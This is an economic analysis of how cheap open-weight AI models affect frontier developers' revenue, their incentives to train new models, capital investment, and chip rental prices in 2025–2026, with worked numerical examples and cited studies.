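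Routing can still help a frontier developer when it makes a new product affordable. A customer service product might be too expensive to run entirely on Claude but profitable if Claude handles only the hardest tenth of the questions and a cheaper model handles the rest. Anthropic then earns money from a product that would not otherwise exist.

### Customers who move from frontier models to open ones

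Some companies have started with a frontier model and moved to an open one once they understood the work well. Thomson Reuters built a model on Alibaba's Qwen for document reviews that it had previously run on Claude, Nolan reports. Harvey, a legal technology company that OpenAI has invested in, used to customize closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It built its newest model on Kimi K3 and says the model beats Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on complex legal tasks. Both companies have plenty of specialized legal material and a large volume of similar work, so they have more to gain than most customers from customizing an open model.

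These moves had not visibly reduced total spending on OpenAI or Anthropic by August, according to Kharazian at Ramp. The share of businesses paying Anthropic rose by 1.1 percentage points in July, to 43.5%, but that share doesn't measure how much each business spends. A company that moves 90% of its work to an open model and keeps Claude for the rest still counts as an Anthropic customer.

Kharazian also thinks that Fable 5 reached the limit of what businesses will pay for the best model. It accounted for only 11.4% of Ramp customers' spending on Anthropic's models. The share was about 20% on Vercel, where Fable 5 had returned on July 1 after a three-week suspension under American export controls. Software developers may be more willing to upgrade than businesses in general, but both groups spent most of their Anthropic money on the company's less expensive models.

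### Why a developer would release its weights

Open models can keep putting pressure on frontier developers' revenue only if someone keeps paying to train them. Economists have proposed several reasons why a company would fund a model and then let competitors sell it.

A developer that gives its model away can earn money from related services such as hosting. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) describes a theoretical model of this strategy by the economist Matthew Leisten, in which demand for these services grows as other people build more applications on the AI model. DeepSeek shows that hosting can be profitable even at low prices. Its API business had a gross margin of about 83% in the first seven months of 2026, although the company as a whole lost money. Its total revenue for those months was $71 million, less than Anthropic earned on an average day in the third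 quarter.

Another possible reason is that customers gradually become attached to the model. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, analyze a company that adapts a developer's model for its own product and may switch to a rival's model later. The more it uses the first model, the better it gets at adapting it. Openness encourages this use, but it also publishes knowledge that makes the rival's model easier to adopt. The developer's best strategy depends on how much the customer learns that applies only to the first model:

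- If it learns little, the developer opens the model completely, charges a high fee while it can, and lets the customer leave.
- If it learns a moderate amount, the developer keeps the high fee but restricts openness to make leaving harder.
- If it learns a lot, the developer charges a low fee and opens the model further, because the customer's experience is enough to keep it from leaving.

When customers learn a lot from using a model, cheap access leads to later sales for the developer that offered it. If that developer is Moonshot or Alibaba, these customers become harder for frontier developers to win. This would change if AI coding tools made it easy to move a product to another model, because experience with the first model would matter less.

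A developer may also learn from what others build with its models. Xu and colleagues cite a count of more than 150,000 published models derived from Qwen alone. Jamison and Yu studied 95 open models from five developers and estimated that 100 additional projects built on a model are associated with an improvement of about 0.05 in the developer's next model, on a quality scale from 0 to 1. That is a large difference, given that the median model scored only 0.17. But the estimate comes from only 62 pairs of successive models, and popular models may have better successors because their developers are more skilled.

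Jamison and Yu conclude that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its costs, so developers must expect large benefits later. This conclusion depends heavily on how they set up their model. They choose the costs to make the model reproduce developers' actual decisions, and the only later benefit they include is learning from other people's projects. If a developer released its weights to hurt a rival or attract investors, their method would count that motive as expected learning.

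Their results also suggest that openness becomes less attractive as models improve. Greater openness is associated with more projects for models that score below about 0.43 and fewer for models that score above that, perhaps because most people can't run very large models themselves. A developer could also earn more from a top model by keeping its weights secret. Meta seems to have followed this logic in 2026, when it released Muse Spark without the weights after years of publishing its Llama models.

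Moonshot published Kimi K3 anyway, but it still wanted to be paid for it. In August it was in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google, asking for up to 30% of what their clouds would earn from K3. If open developers can charge such fees, they will have more money to train the next model, but hosts will have to recover the cost from customers, making open models more expensive to use.

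## Do cheap rivals weaken the reason to train the next frontier model?

In July 2026, just after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, Dean Ball argued in a widely read post that cheap rivals do weaken the reason to train the next frontier model. Ball had advised the White House on AI policy before becoming OpenAI's head of strategic futures. He wrote that open-weight models are "inherently decelerationist" and "deter further AI capex", meaning capital spending on things like data centers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reproduces the whole post in *On Kimi K3*.

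*The Cheap Model That Is Hampering AI Development* (Chizhik, 2026) describes the dispute that followed. Ball explained that he meant the speed at which the best models improve, and that open models do help people adopt AI quickly. But he argued that companies have little reason to spend billions on the next training run if a free model soon matches every expensive one. Neil Chilson, a former official at the US Federal Trade Commission, replied that this holds only if progress means better models, and that solving real problems with AI is acceleration too. Chilson was using a broader definition of progress, so his reply does not rebut Ball's claim about frontier investment. A developer named Krish Ray came closer to challenging that claim by suggesting that wide distribution might be the most effective way to speed up progress. Ball accepted this for the short term but not the long term.

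OpenAI would benefit if customers avoided open models, so Ball has a conflict of interest. But Nathan Lambert, who used to build open models at the research institute Ai2, agrees with him in Interconnects' *Kimi K3*. Lambert expects strong open models to leave OpenAI and Anthropic with less profit to reinvest and to lower their valuations, which would make it harder to raise money. He welcomes the slowdown because it gives society more time to prepare. Mowshowitz says an open release reduces the financial reward for innovation but also lets everyone else build on the model, which he thinks helped speed up the frontier in the past.

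A month earlier, in a passage that Willison quotes, Ball had also written that data centers are being built on the assumption that American developers can sell to nearly the whole world, and that nobody builds a $100 billion data center to serve 100 approved companies. If investment depends that much on the number of customers, a cheap model that brings in many new ones could make up for some of the profit it takes from frontier developers.

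### What an upgrade is worth

A developer's current income and its reason to train a better model are separate things, and a cheap rival can reduce the first without touching the second. A simple model shows how. Let f(x) be the value to a customer of one day's use of a model that cost x to train. The best open model cost x and is free. One company sells a closed model that cost more, y. Each of its n customers will pay up to the difference in value, so the company earns

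n(f(y) − f(x))

per day, ignoring the cost of serving them. If the closed model is worth $10 a day, the open one is worth $4 and there are 100 customers, the company earns $600 a day. When the open model improves to $7, this falls to $300.

Now suppose the company can train a model worth $12, at a cost of z. The upgrade would raise revenue from $600 to $800 if the open model is worth $4, and from $300 to $500 if it is worth $7. The gain is $200 either way, because the open model lowers revenue by the same amount before and after the upgrade. In symbols, the gain is n(f(z) − f(y)), which does not depend on x.

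The result changes if the company expects the open model to overtake its current one. Suppose the company is planning for the next 180 days and expects an open model worth $11 to arrive after 60. If it doesn't upgrade, it earns $600 a day for 60 days and then nothing. If it does, it earns $800 a day for 60 days and $100 a day for the other 120. The upgrade is therefore worth $24,000, compared with $36,000 if the open model had stayed at $4. If training costs $30,000, the company would train the new model if it expected the open model to stay at $4, but not if it expected the $11 model.

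For a planning period of m days in which the better open model, which cost x′ to train, arrives after k days, the gain is

n[k(f(z) − f(y)) + (m − k)(f(z) − f(x′))]

The expected open release reduces this gain by $12,000 for any upgrade that stays ahead of the open model. An upgrade to $15 would be worth $78,000 instead of $90,000, a loss of 13%. An upgrade to $10.50 would be worth $3,000 instead of $9,000, a loss of two-thirds, because the open model would overtake it after 60 days. So the expected release discourages small upgrades most. It may even push a developer toward a larger upgrade, if that doesn't cost too much more.

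So Ball's argument is strongest when investors expect future open models to outperform the closed models already on sale. An open model that improves but remains behind those closed models leaves less money for training, which can also stop an upgrade, but it doesn't make the upgrade less valuable.

### When the cheap model brings new customers

The calculation so far holds the number of customers at 100. But people who start with a free model may later pay for a better one, and each additional customer increases the gain from an upgrade. The table shows what happens if the open model's improvement to $7 also brings the closed company more customers.

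| | Open model worth $4, 100 customers | Open model worth $7, 100 customers | Open model worth $7, 150 customers | Open model worth $7, 200 customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue per day now | $600 | $300 | $450 | $600 |
| Revenue per day after upgrading to $12 | $800 | $500 | $750 | $1,000 |
| Gain from the upgrade | $200 | $200 | $300 | $400 |

The company needs twice as many customers to earn what it did before, which would also double the value of the upgrade. With 150 customers, it earns a quarter less than before, but the upgrade is worth 50% more. A cheap rival could therefore lower the leader's revenue while strengthening its reason to train a better model.

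The main objection is that the new customers may care less about extra capability. Suppose the 100 new customers will pay $3 a day for the current model, like everyone else, but would pay only 50 cents more for the upgrade. If the company sells only the new model, at one price, the best it can do is charge everyone $3.50 and earn $700 a day, a gain of $100. It can earn $800, a gain of $200, by keeping the old model at $3 for the new customers and charging the original ones $5 for the new model. But the upgrade would have added the same $200 without the new customers, even though they double the size of the market.

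Developers do sell this way, so the kind of work new customers bring matters. Zhang and colleagues estimated how strongly capability affects the choice of model in twelve kinds of use on OpenRouter, with data up to May 2025. A one-standard-deviation increase in capability multiplied a model's share by about 20 in programming, 4.5 in legal work and 1.7 in trivia. A cheap model that leads to more programming probably adds much more to the reward for building a better model than one that leads to more trivia apps.

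Customers as a whole may also have become less sensitive to capability as the market grew. The same increase multiplied a model's share across the platform by about 24 before May 2025 and by about 13 afterward. Less demanding new customers could explain the drop, but Zhang and colleagues point out that traffic also became concentrated on a few frontier models with similar capabilities. Differences between those models would then be a poor guide to what customers would pay for a large improvement.

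### When competition pushes the leader forward

The simple model has only one closed developer. If there were two with equally good AI models, a price war could leave neither earning much. In practice, closed developers keep some profit because their models have different strengths, and one may be better at coding while another is better at writing.

Economists have long disagreed about whether competitive pressure helps innovation. In 1962 Kenneth Arrow argued that a monopolist gains less from an invention than a newcomer does, because the new product partly replaces the monopolist's existing sales. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a good example of such replacement. Zhang and colleagues report that it had more than 80% of paid revenue on OpenRouter in early 2025, then lost three quarters of its share within four weeks of Anthropic releasing its successor, although comparable rivals also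 came out in those weeks. A developer that expects to lose its old sales to rivals anyway has less reason to protect them by delaying a new model.

Philippe Aghion and colleagues later argued that the effect of competition depends on how close the companies are. Suppose two developers have equally good models and avoid a price war, so each makes a profit of $100 a day. Moving ahead would raise a developer's daily profit to $200, a gain of $100. If a price war had already reduced both their profits to zero, moving ahead would gain the full $200, so stronger competition would double the reward.

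The same price war discourages a developer that is behind and can at best catch up, because catching up used to bring in $100 a day and now brings in nothing. Aghion and colleagues therefore expected innovation to rise with competition at first and then fall, as more industries came to consist of a leader and discouraged followers.

Competition gives a developer more reason to upgrade if it reduces what the developer would earn without the new model by more than it reduces what it would earn with it. The price cuts of 2026 could have had this effect on OpenAI and Anthropic, which were close rivals and had little to gain from keeping their existing models. But a cheap follower that matches each new model within months also takes some of the profit the developer hoped to make after upgrading.

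Competition may have sped up the leading developers after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Mowshowitz writes that R1's free app, which let users see the model's reasoning, forced other developers to show their models' reasoning and to release models and features sooner. But releasing a finished model sooner is easier than developing a better one, so the earlier releases don't show that research got faster.

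Zhang and colleagues built a model of the race that is less favorable to competition than the simple example. In their model customers differ in what suits them, so a better rival takes some customers away completely and leaves the rest paying the same price. The developer then has a smaller business to improve. With prices fixed, the value of a small increase in capability is proportional to

s(1 + 2.74(1 − s))

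where s is the developer's share of the market and 2.74 is their estimate of how sensitive customers are to capability. Suppose a rival's improvement reduces the share from 27%, roughly that of a leading developer in their data, to 20%. The developer's profit falls by 26% and the value of the improvement falls by 21%.

Market growth can reverse this too. The market would have to grow by 27% to restore the value of the improvement and by 35% to restore the profit, so the reason to improve recovers first, as in the simple example. A better rival would raise the value of improving only for a product with more than 68% of the market, and the largest share any model had was 47%.

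Zhang and colleagues also simulated when developers would choose to release new models. Competing developers released more often than a cartel would have, which supports the view that rivalry speeds up the race. The result applies only to release costs at which the simulation settles into a stable pattern.

### Followers who learn from the leader

Lambert argues that catching up is cheaper than inventing the next approach, because the leader has already shown what works. A follower can also train its model on a stronger model's outputs, a method called distillation, and so benefit from the leader's spending without sharing the cost.

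Mowshowitz thinks distillation from Claude was clearly part of how Moonshot built Kimi K3, but far from all of it. One user he quotes found that K3 introduced itself as Claude about one time in ten. Another commentator, Gavin Leech, guesses that distillation accounted for 15% of K3's unusually large benchmark gains. Lambert thinks distillation contributed little and mostly credits Moonshot's own engineering. Moonshot says that K3's design and training methods made it about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2 at turning computing power into capability.

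Estimates of how far K3 trailed the best closed models also vary. Lambert puts the gap at three to five months, while Mowshowitz says at least four and most likely six. He also quotes the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who puts K3 about eight months behind in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Mozilla reports an average gap of about four months between open and closed models in general.

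The length of this gap determines how long a new model can earn extra money. Return to the simple example and suppose the open model has just caught up at $10. The leader now earns nothing unless it upgrades. If it moves to $12 and the open model needs another L days to match it, the upgrade earns

n(f(z) − f(y))L

With 100 customers and a gap of 180 days, the upgrade is worth $36,000 to the leader. With a gap of 120 days, it is worth $24,000, and the leader would need 150 customers to make up the difference. If followers halve the gap, the market has to double for the upgrade to be worth the same amount.

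The UK's AI Security Institute found that open models' lag on narrow cybersecurity tasks shrank from 6–10 months to 4–7, according to Mowshowitz. If the lag in commercially useful work shrank in the same proportion, the market would need to be about 45% larger to offset the leader's shorter lead, based on the midpoints of those ranges. The market could plausibly grow that much within a year, but this would cancel out open models' effect on the leader only if they caused the growth, or at least didn't slow it.

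Developers can still charge a high price for a model during a short lead. Mowshowitz writes that for a large share of his own use he would pay ten times as much for Fable or GPT-5.6 Sol as for slightly older models. But customers have little reason to pay more for tasks that a cheaper model can handle. In Mozilla's comparison of coding ability, both open and closed models could handle tasks that take a skilled person less than eight hours, while only closed models could so far handle those that take 8 to 12 hours.

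A follower's model may also take longer to win customers than to match the leader's scores. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new K3 subscriptions three days after unveiling the model because it had run out of computing capacity. Publishing the weights removes that limit by letting companies with more chips serve the model, so an open-weight follower threatens the leader more than an equally good closed one that is short of chips.

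Frontier developers can also learn from their cheaper rivals. Moonshot described K3's new architecture publicly, and Lambert traces one of its components to ideas that academics published in late 2024. A frontier developer that adopts such an idea can train its next model more cheaply. The benefit may be modest in K3's case, since Leech attributes only 10% of K3's unusual gains to innovations that Western developers didn't already have.

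### How quickly a frontier model loses its customers

Zhang and colleagues' data show that models have short commercial lives on OpenRouter. They define a frontier model as one among the most capable tenth of those on sale when it arrived. Measured from its fourth week, the median frontier model's share of revenue fell by half in 12 weeks and by three quarters in 20. After a year it had fallen by 96%.

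The estimate of who gained the lost share assumes that customers' opinion of older models with unchanged prices stays constant. If the combined share of those older models falls by 5% in a week, better alternatives must have drawn customers away, and every other model should lose 5% for the same reason. Each newer model's gains then show how much of the loss it caused. Newer models from rival developers accounted for 84% of the average decline in a frontier model's share during its first year, the same developer's newer models for 14%, and price cuts on older models for almost nothing.

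The calculation uses 28 models that were still on sale after a year, and the rivals' share depends partly on the method. It falls to about two thirds under another definition of a frontier model, and to 53% if the comparison uses only models at least a year old. Another version of the estimate allows for customers switching more readily between one developer's models than between developers. In that version, the developer's own successors take about a third.

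The timing of releases can't show whether new rivals cause a model to lose share. A model's share fell by about 23% on average in the four weeks after a comparable rival appeared, but it also fell by about 21% in the few four-week periods when none did. New rivals arrive so often, more than one every two weeks, that their effects overlap.

These rivals include OpenAI's and Anthropic's most expensive models as well as cheap ones, so we can't tell from the result how much business the cheap ones took. But it does show that a developer shouldn't count on selling the same model for long.

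The median model's revenue fell much less than its share. Total paid revenue on OpenRouter grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier model's first year, so the median surviving model earned only 8% less at the end of that year than in its fourth week. Under the other definition of a frontier model, the decline was 39%.

But OpenRouter's revenue grew much faster than the total revenue of OpenAI or Anthropic. If the market had grown only as fast as those companies did, the median model's revenue would have fallen by 67% to 78%. That is probably closer to what a developer experiences across its whole business, though loyal corporate customers would slow the fall. Zhang and colleagues expect a faster fall in developers' own consumer apps, which usually switch everyone to the new model when it comes out.

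They also calculated how much a model earns over its life for each dollar of annualized revenue it has reached by its fourth week. The table's last column uses their figures to calculate the annualized revenue a model would need to repay a $400 million training run, assuming a 60% gross margin.

| Growth of the market per year | Lifetime revenue per dollar of early annual revenue | Early annual revenue needed to repay $400 million |
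|---|---|---|
| None | $0.40 | $1.67 billion |
| 2.7-fold | $0.53 | $1.26 billion |
| 4.5-fold | $0.65 | $1.03 billion |
| 12.6-fold, as on OpenRouter | $1.20 | $0.56 billion |

A growing market makes a training run much easier to repay, but it adds less to revenue than its growth rate suggests. If the market grows 4.5-fold in a year, a model's lifetime revenue is only about 60% higher than it would be without growth. This is because the model loses most of its share before much of the growth arrives, and customers who come a year after its release mostly pay to use its successors.

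Developers can still justify the investment, partly because they can build several models from the same base and carry methods, data and experience into the next one. Zhang and colleagues estimate that this advantage fades by about 40% to 50% a year, far more slowly than a single model's share does. A developer can therefore earn a return on earlier research from customers who arrive late, provided it is still near the frontier when they come.

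By their formula, a leading developer that released nothing new while its rivals kept improving would lose about 87% of its market share in a year. This gives developers a strong reason to keep releasing new models, even when each one earns less than they would like, as long as they can pay for it. The same reason made upgrading worthwhile in the simple example once the open model had caught up.

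Open-weight models would keep some of this pressure on even if every closed developer stopped improving its models. Zhang and colleagues calculate that each closed developer would then still lose about 41% of its share to open alternatives in a year. This figure may well be too high, because it assumes that open models would keep improving as fast as the frontier does now. Developers who learn from the leaders would probably slow down if the leaders stopped. The calculation also represents open alternatives with a mixed group of free services, small models and models the researchers couldn't identify, and counts major open models such as DeepSeek's as ordinary competitors.

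### Whether the race attracts too much investment

Part of a developer's profit from a better model comes from taking business from rivals, which benefits the developer but not the industry as a whole. This could lead companies to spend more on developing a better model than the improvement is worth. But customers often gain more from a better model than they pay for it, and a developer has no reason to count the part of that gain it can't collect.

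Zhang and colleagues found that the benefit to customers that a developer can't collect is larger than the profit it takes from rivals. They treat the market as three closed developers with 27% each, and alternatives sold at cost with the remaining 19%. When one developer improves its model, it gains customers from the other 73% of the market. Its two rivals hold 54 points of that, so about 74% of those customers come from companies that lose profit. The other 26% come from the alternatives, which earn no profit. Under their assumptions about pricing, the profit taken from rivals is also 74% of the customer benefit that the developer can't collect. Investment is therefore too low by this measure, and a small improvement is worth 17% more to the developers and customers together than to the developer that makes it.

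If the best open model moved closer to the frontier, the ratio would fall from 74% to 51%, because developers would win more of their customers from models that earn no profit. Better open models would widen the gap between what a frontier improvement is worth to everyone and what its developer can earn from it. This fits Ball's concern that private companies may not pay for enough frontier research, though it doesn't show how much less they would spend.

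The estimate leaves out any harm from more capable AI, so a shortfall in investment here means only that customers and developers would gain from more investment. The estimate is also based on OpenRouter's customers, and large companies that switch less readily would give a frontier developer more time to earn back its costs.

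## Does extra demand bring more capital to frontier developers?

A larger market can make the next model more valuable to its developer, but the developer still needs money to train it. Some of that money comes from existing customers. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic earned $16.3 billion, spent $2.4 billion on serving customers, and spent another $9.7 billion on computing for research and future models. Anthropic's customers were therefore already paying for a lot of frontier research.

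Anthropic has received much more capital from investors than from its own cash flow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that the company has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it. Its cash flow in the first half of the year was $3.9 billion.

Investors pay for revenue they expect later, so a change in demand can greatly affect how much a developer can raise. Suppose they value a developer at 20 times its annual revenue. If they come to expect another $1 billion a year, the company is worth $20 billion more, and selling a 5% stake raises an extra $1 billion. But a cheap rival can also lower that multiple. If expected revenue grows by 50% while the multiple falls from 20 to 10, the developer is worth 25% less than before.

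Cloud companies also provide capital when they use their own profits or borrowed money to build data centers that developers pay to use over many years. However, they can rent the same machines to businesses that run open models. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, says customers who spend more on AI also buy more ordinary computing, storage and networking. Amazon can therefore profit from cheap AI whichever model its customers choose.

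Google and Meta can pay for their models out of advertising revenue, so they depend less on selling tokens. Meta says its Muse model is "very compute-intensive to run" and expects to make it more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. A company without another business would have to persuade investors to cover the running costs until then.

Some of the money that goes to cloud companies and chipmakers returns to frontier developers as investment. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia have all invested in Anthropic, for example. But these companies could also spend their profits on their own models or on open ones.

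### Why Nvidia supports open models

AI models and chips are complements, meaning they are used together, so cheaper models can increase demand for chips. Suppose a company spends $100,000 a month on a closed model whose developer has a 60% gross margin. The developer keeps $60,000 and spends $40,000 on chips, electricity and other serving costs. If the company switches to an open model from a host that sells at cost, the full $100,000 pays for serving. Even if the company halves its budget, it pays for $50,000 of serving, which is more than before.

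In practice, hosts keep some profit, so chipmakers often gain less, but the gain is still a good reason for Nvidia to develop its Nemotron open models. In *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*, Kerravala (2026) links to his earlier analysis of Nvidia's deal with Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. He called the deal a bet on open models.

Open models may also give Nvidia a wider range of customers. Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and now sells them to other companies. A small company that hosts open models can't design a chip, so it has to buy or rent someone else's.

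Nvidia doesn't want frontier developers to fail, because they use huge numbers of chips for training. But if a shift to open models increases total chip use, Nvidia can gain even if the shift costs OpenAI or Anthropic money. Nvidia's support for open models is therefore weak evidence that those models help frontier developers.

### The DeepSeek shock

In January 2025, investors had to decide whether cheap AI was good or bad for chip demand. The Obsolete Newsletter reported in February that DeepSeek's R1 model matched OpenAI's o1 on important benchmarks and cost about 27 times less to use. On January 27, Nvidia lost about $600 billion in market value, a record at the time, and American AI infrastructure companies together lost nearly $1 trillion.

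Bruegel's *How DeepSeek has changed artificial intelligence and what it means for Europe* (2025) explains why many investors were premature in concluding that the industry would need far fewer chips after DeepSeek appeared to train a leading model for only a few million dollars. That figure covered only R1's final stage of training, not the model it was built on. R1 was also one of a new type of model that uses more computing per request because it reasons at length before answering. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that DeepSeek's efficiency gain was about fourfold after adjusting for performance, in line with the existing trend.

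Nvidia's shares recovered quickly. By the time of the newsletter's report, they were down only 1% for the month.

The large cloud companies kept their spending plans. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote "Jevons paradox strikes again!" and predicted that AI use would skyrocket. Microsoft had announced on January 3 that it would spend about $80 billion on AI data centers in its current fiscal year. Meta announced a budget of up to $65 billion on January 24, three days before Nvidia's shares fell. OpenAI and Oracle had already announced Stargate, a data center project worth $100 billion to $500 billion. In early February, Alphabet (Google's parent company) announced plans to spend about $75 billion, and Amazon about $100 billion.

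DeepSeek can't have caused much of this planned spending. Companies take months to prepare such budgets, and even the February announcements came too soon for cheaper models to have brought in many new cloud customers. But DeepSeek didn't frighten these companies into cutting their plans either.

Cheaper AI could have had more influence on capital spending later in 2025. Fitzgerald's growth rates imply that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent about $250 billion on capital projects in 2024 and $114 billion in the third quarter of 2025 alone. The third-quarter figure is equivalent to roughly $457 billion a year, compared with the roughly $320 billion they had planned at the start of the year. The comparison is approximate because Microsoft's plan covered a different twelve months. The companies clearly decided to spend more during 2025, but AI models were also improving quickly,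 and the totals don't show how much of the increase came from lower prices.

Chip rents are a better guide to the immediate effect, because they can change within weeks. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported that rents for Nvidia's H100 chip "exploded" after DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024, and that DeepSeek's later R1 model didn't slow the increase. V3 was open-weight, and other companies' need for chips to host it may have contributed, but demand for chips was also rising for other reasons. Still, investors were wrong to fear that cheap models would soon leave chips idle.

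Investors in OpenAI remained optimistic too. In the week of the crash, SoftBank was reportedly trying to invest up to $25 billion in OpenAI at a valuation close to $300 billion, nearly double the October valuation of $157 billion. According to the newsletter, this valuation made no sense if AI was about to become a commodity, because commodity producers aren't worth dozens of times their revenue. But an investor could reasonably have been optimistic about OpenAI and pessimistic about Nvidia, because if models need fewer chips, Nvidia sells less and OpenAI's costs fall.

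### What the cloud companies planned in 2026

Phillips reports that the largest American cloud companies are on track for about $800 billion of capital spending in 2026, and that Goldman Sachs forecasts $1.1 trillion in 2027. Fitzgerald counts only four companies and shows how their plans for 2026 changed during the year.

| Planned spending for 2026, in billions | January | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
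| Amazon | $200 | $220 | $220 |
| Google | $175–185 | $195–205 | $195–205 |
| Meta | $115–135 | $130–145 | $135–145 |
| Microsoft | at least $140 (estimate) | $175 | $170 |
| Total | at least $640 | $720–745 | $720–740 |

By January the four companies already planned to spend nearly 90% of what they now expect to spend. The total hardly changed between the July and October columns, the period when OpenAI and Anthropic made their main price cuts. Microsoft lowered its figure because other companies delivered data center capacity late. We therefore can't learn much about the effect of this year's price cuts from this year's capital spending.

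The plans for 2027 are more informative because the companies discussed them after the cuts. In October, Amazon expected to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Google expected a significant increase. At the very least, the companies still planned to expand despite falling token prices, and they had orders to justify it. 新浪网's *谷歌暴跌、亚马逊失血、微软发债* (2026), a Chinese report on the companies' results, says that customers were queuing for computing and that order books ran into 2028.

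The expansion is becoming harder to pay for. The four companies' combined free cash flow, the money left after running costs and capital spending, fell to $62 billion over the past twelve months, from $209 billion a year earlier. It was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta in the third quarter. If the four companies keep increasing their spending, they will depend more on lenders and shareholders. Microsoft has already issued new debt.

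### Investors' reaction to cheaper tokens

In October, Phillips wrote that investors had largely dismissed the falling price of tokens by citing the Jevons paradox. By late November, he reported a sharp sell-off in AI shares and growing impatience for profits. In his view, Wall Street cares about "AI dollars" rather than tokens, and spending had slowed. But AI shares were volatile, and on the last Friday of November they helped lift the Nasdaq 100 by 2.6%.

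Phillips also argues that the industry's costs are "underwater" and getting worse, because token prices have fallen while chip rents have risen. Those trends alone can't prove this, because efficiency gains can outweigh higher rents. Anthropic spent $2.4 billion serving customers in the first half of the year, only about 15% of its revenue. Its research and other costs are the larger problem.

Price cuts are especially worrying for a company about to go public. Axios notes that the valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic depend on frontier AI remaining scarce and lucrative. Customers can also leave quickly, and Kharazian at Ramp told Phillips that a new model can move "billions of dollars of business spend" between providers within a month. An investor might therefore expect the AI market to grow enormously and still pay less for a share of any one developer.

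Investors in chipmakers have less reason to care which developer wins. Nvidia reported data center revenue of $107.6 billion for its latest quarter, up 110% from a year earlier and more than six times Anthropic's most recent quarterly revenue. After the token price cuts, Nvidia also raised its growth forecast for its next fiscal year from about 70% to 75%.

### Why chip rents rose while token prices fell

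The price of a token depends on competition between models, while the price of renting a chip depends on total demand for computing and the supply of chips. When cheaper tokens raise total chip use, the additional chips need data centers, electricity and networking equipment, which take time to put in place. Until these are ready, companies bid against one another for existing chips.

Spot rents for Nvidia's B200 chip rose steadily in the second half of 2026. They were 28% higher in November than in May, according to Silicon Data figures reported in 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*, a short Chinese news item.

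| Type of B200 rental | Change in rent |
|---|---|
| Immediate rental | up 28% |
| 12-month contract | up 22% |
| 24-month contract | up 14% |

The smaller increases on longer contracts suggest that renters expected the shortage to ease. A 24-month contract covers two years at one price. If 12-month and 24-month contracts had cost the same per hour in May, increases of 22% and 14% would imply an increase of only about 6% for the second year. Owners may also have offered better terms to customers who committed for longer.

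Customers have been renewing long leases on Nvidia's Hopper chips at up to twice the original rent, even though the chips are several years old and old chips usually lose value when better ones arrive. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, described these renewals on the company's November earnings call, according to 东方财富网's *直击英伟达财报电话会 Token降价、旧芯片涨租* (2026). Nvidia has an interest in making its old chips look valuable.

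The size of the increase is uncertain because few rental prices are public. For the H100, the best-known Hopper chip, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports an average of $2.74 for actual rentals and a median advertised price of $3.53. That gap is as large as the six-month rise in B200 rents, so comparing a figure from one source with a later figure from another could show an increase that never happened.

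Token use has grown quickly enough to put pressure on the supply of chips. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports that the average price fell 39% from October and spending rose only 8%. Serving customers would have taken 79% more chip time if each token needed as much as before, or about 9% more if chip time per token fell as much as the price did. The true figure is hard to know because stored input and smaller models use much less chip time, but even 9% in one month is a lot for an industry that takes years to build a data center.

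### Who receives the extra money

Rising chip rents move income from model developers to chip owners. In the earlier example, a rival forced a developer's price down from $10 to $7 per million tokens, and usage rose by 53%. The last column below adds a 28% increase in chip rents, assuming the whole serving cost is rent.

| Per day | Before | Price falls, rents unchanged | Price falls, rents rise 28% |
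|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' spending | $1,000 | $1,074 | $1,074 |
| Payments to chip owners | $400 | $614 | $785 |
| Developer's gross profit | $600 | $460 | $289 |

Customers spend 7% more in both cases, but higher rents cut the developer's gross profit by more than half. Chip owners receive nearly twice as much as before. The developer can avoid some of this loss by making its models more efficient. If each chip could serve 50% more tokens, the developer would pay $524 a day even at the higher rent, and its gross profit would recover to $550.

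A developer also avoids the increase if it has already agreed on a price. Anthropic had long contracts for some of its computing but had to rent more at short notice. Rijo quotes Anthropic as saying that the $5.0 billion of short-term computing in its third quarter cost "significantly more" than comparable computing under long contracts. Anthropic didn't say how much more, but if it paid 50% extra, the difference would have been about $1.7 billion, three times its operating loss of $567 million.

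That loss also included $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Without them, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The third quarter therefore illustrates how expensive scarce chips can be, but Anthropic's sales still covered its ordinary costs.

### Serving customers and training on the same chips

Developers can use many of the same chips to serve customers or train models. When demand jumps, a developer has to rent more chips, turn customers away or take chips from its researchers. Kahn's figures suggest that Anthropic spent about four times as much on computing for research as on computing for customers. At that ratio, doubling the computing available to customers would have taken about a quarter of the research budget. The Yicai figures cited earlier imply a smaller total, but research would still have cost well over twice as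 much as serving customers.

Higher rents also make training more expensive for a developer that needs new chips. A training run that uses 50,000 chips for 90 days at $3 an hour each would cost $324 million. If rents rise by 28%, it would cost $415 million, and a developer with a fixed budget could afford 22% less training. The extra demand would have to bring in at least another $91 million in gross profit or investment to pay for the same run.

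Open models can cause this problem even when they bring frontier developers no revenue. If a company moves its customer service from Claude to a DeepSeek model hosted by another company, Anthropic loses the sale, and the host rents chips that Anthropic might have wanted for training. If the new model costs less, the customer may also process more requests and need more chips. Market expansion that goes entirely to open models can therefore slow frontier development for a while.

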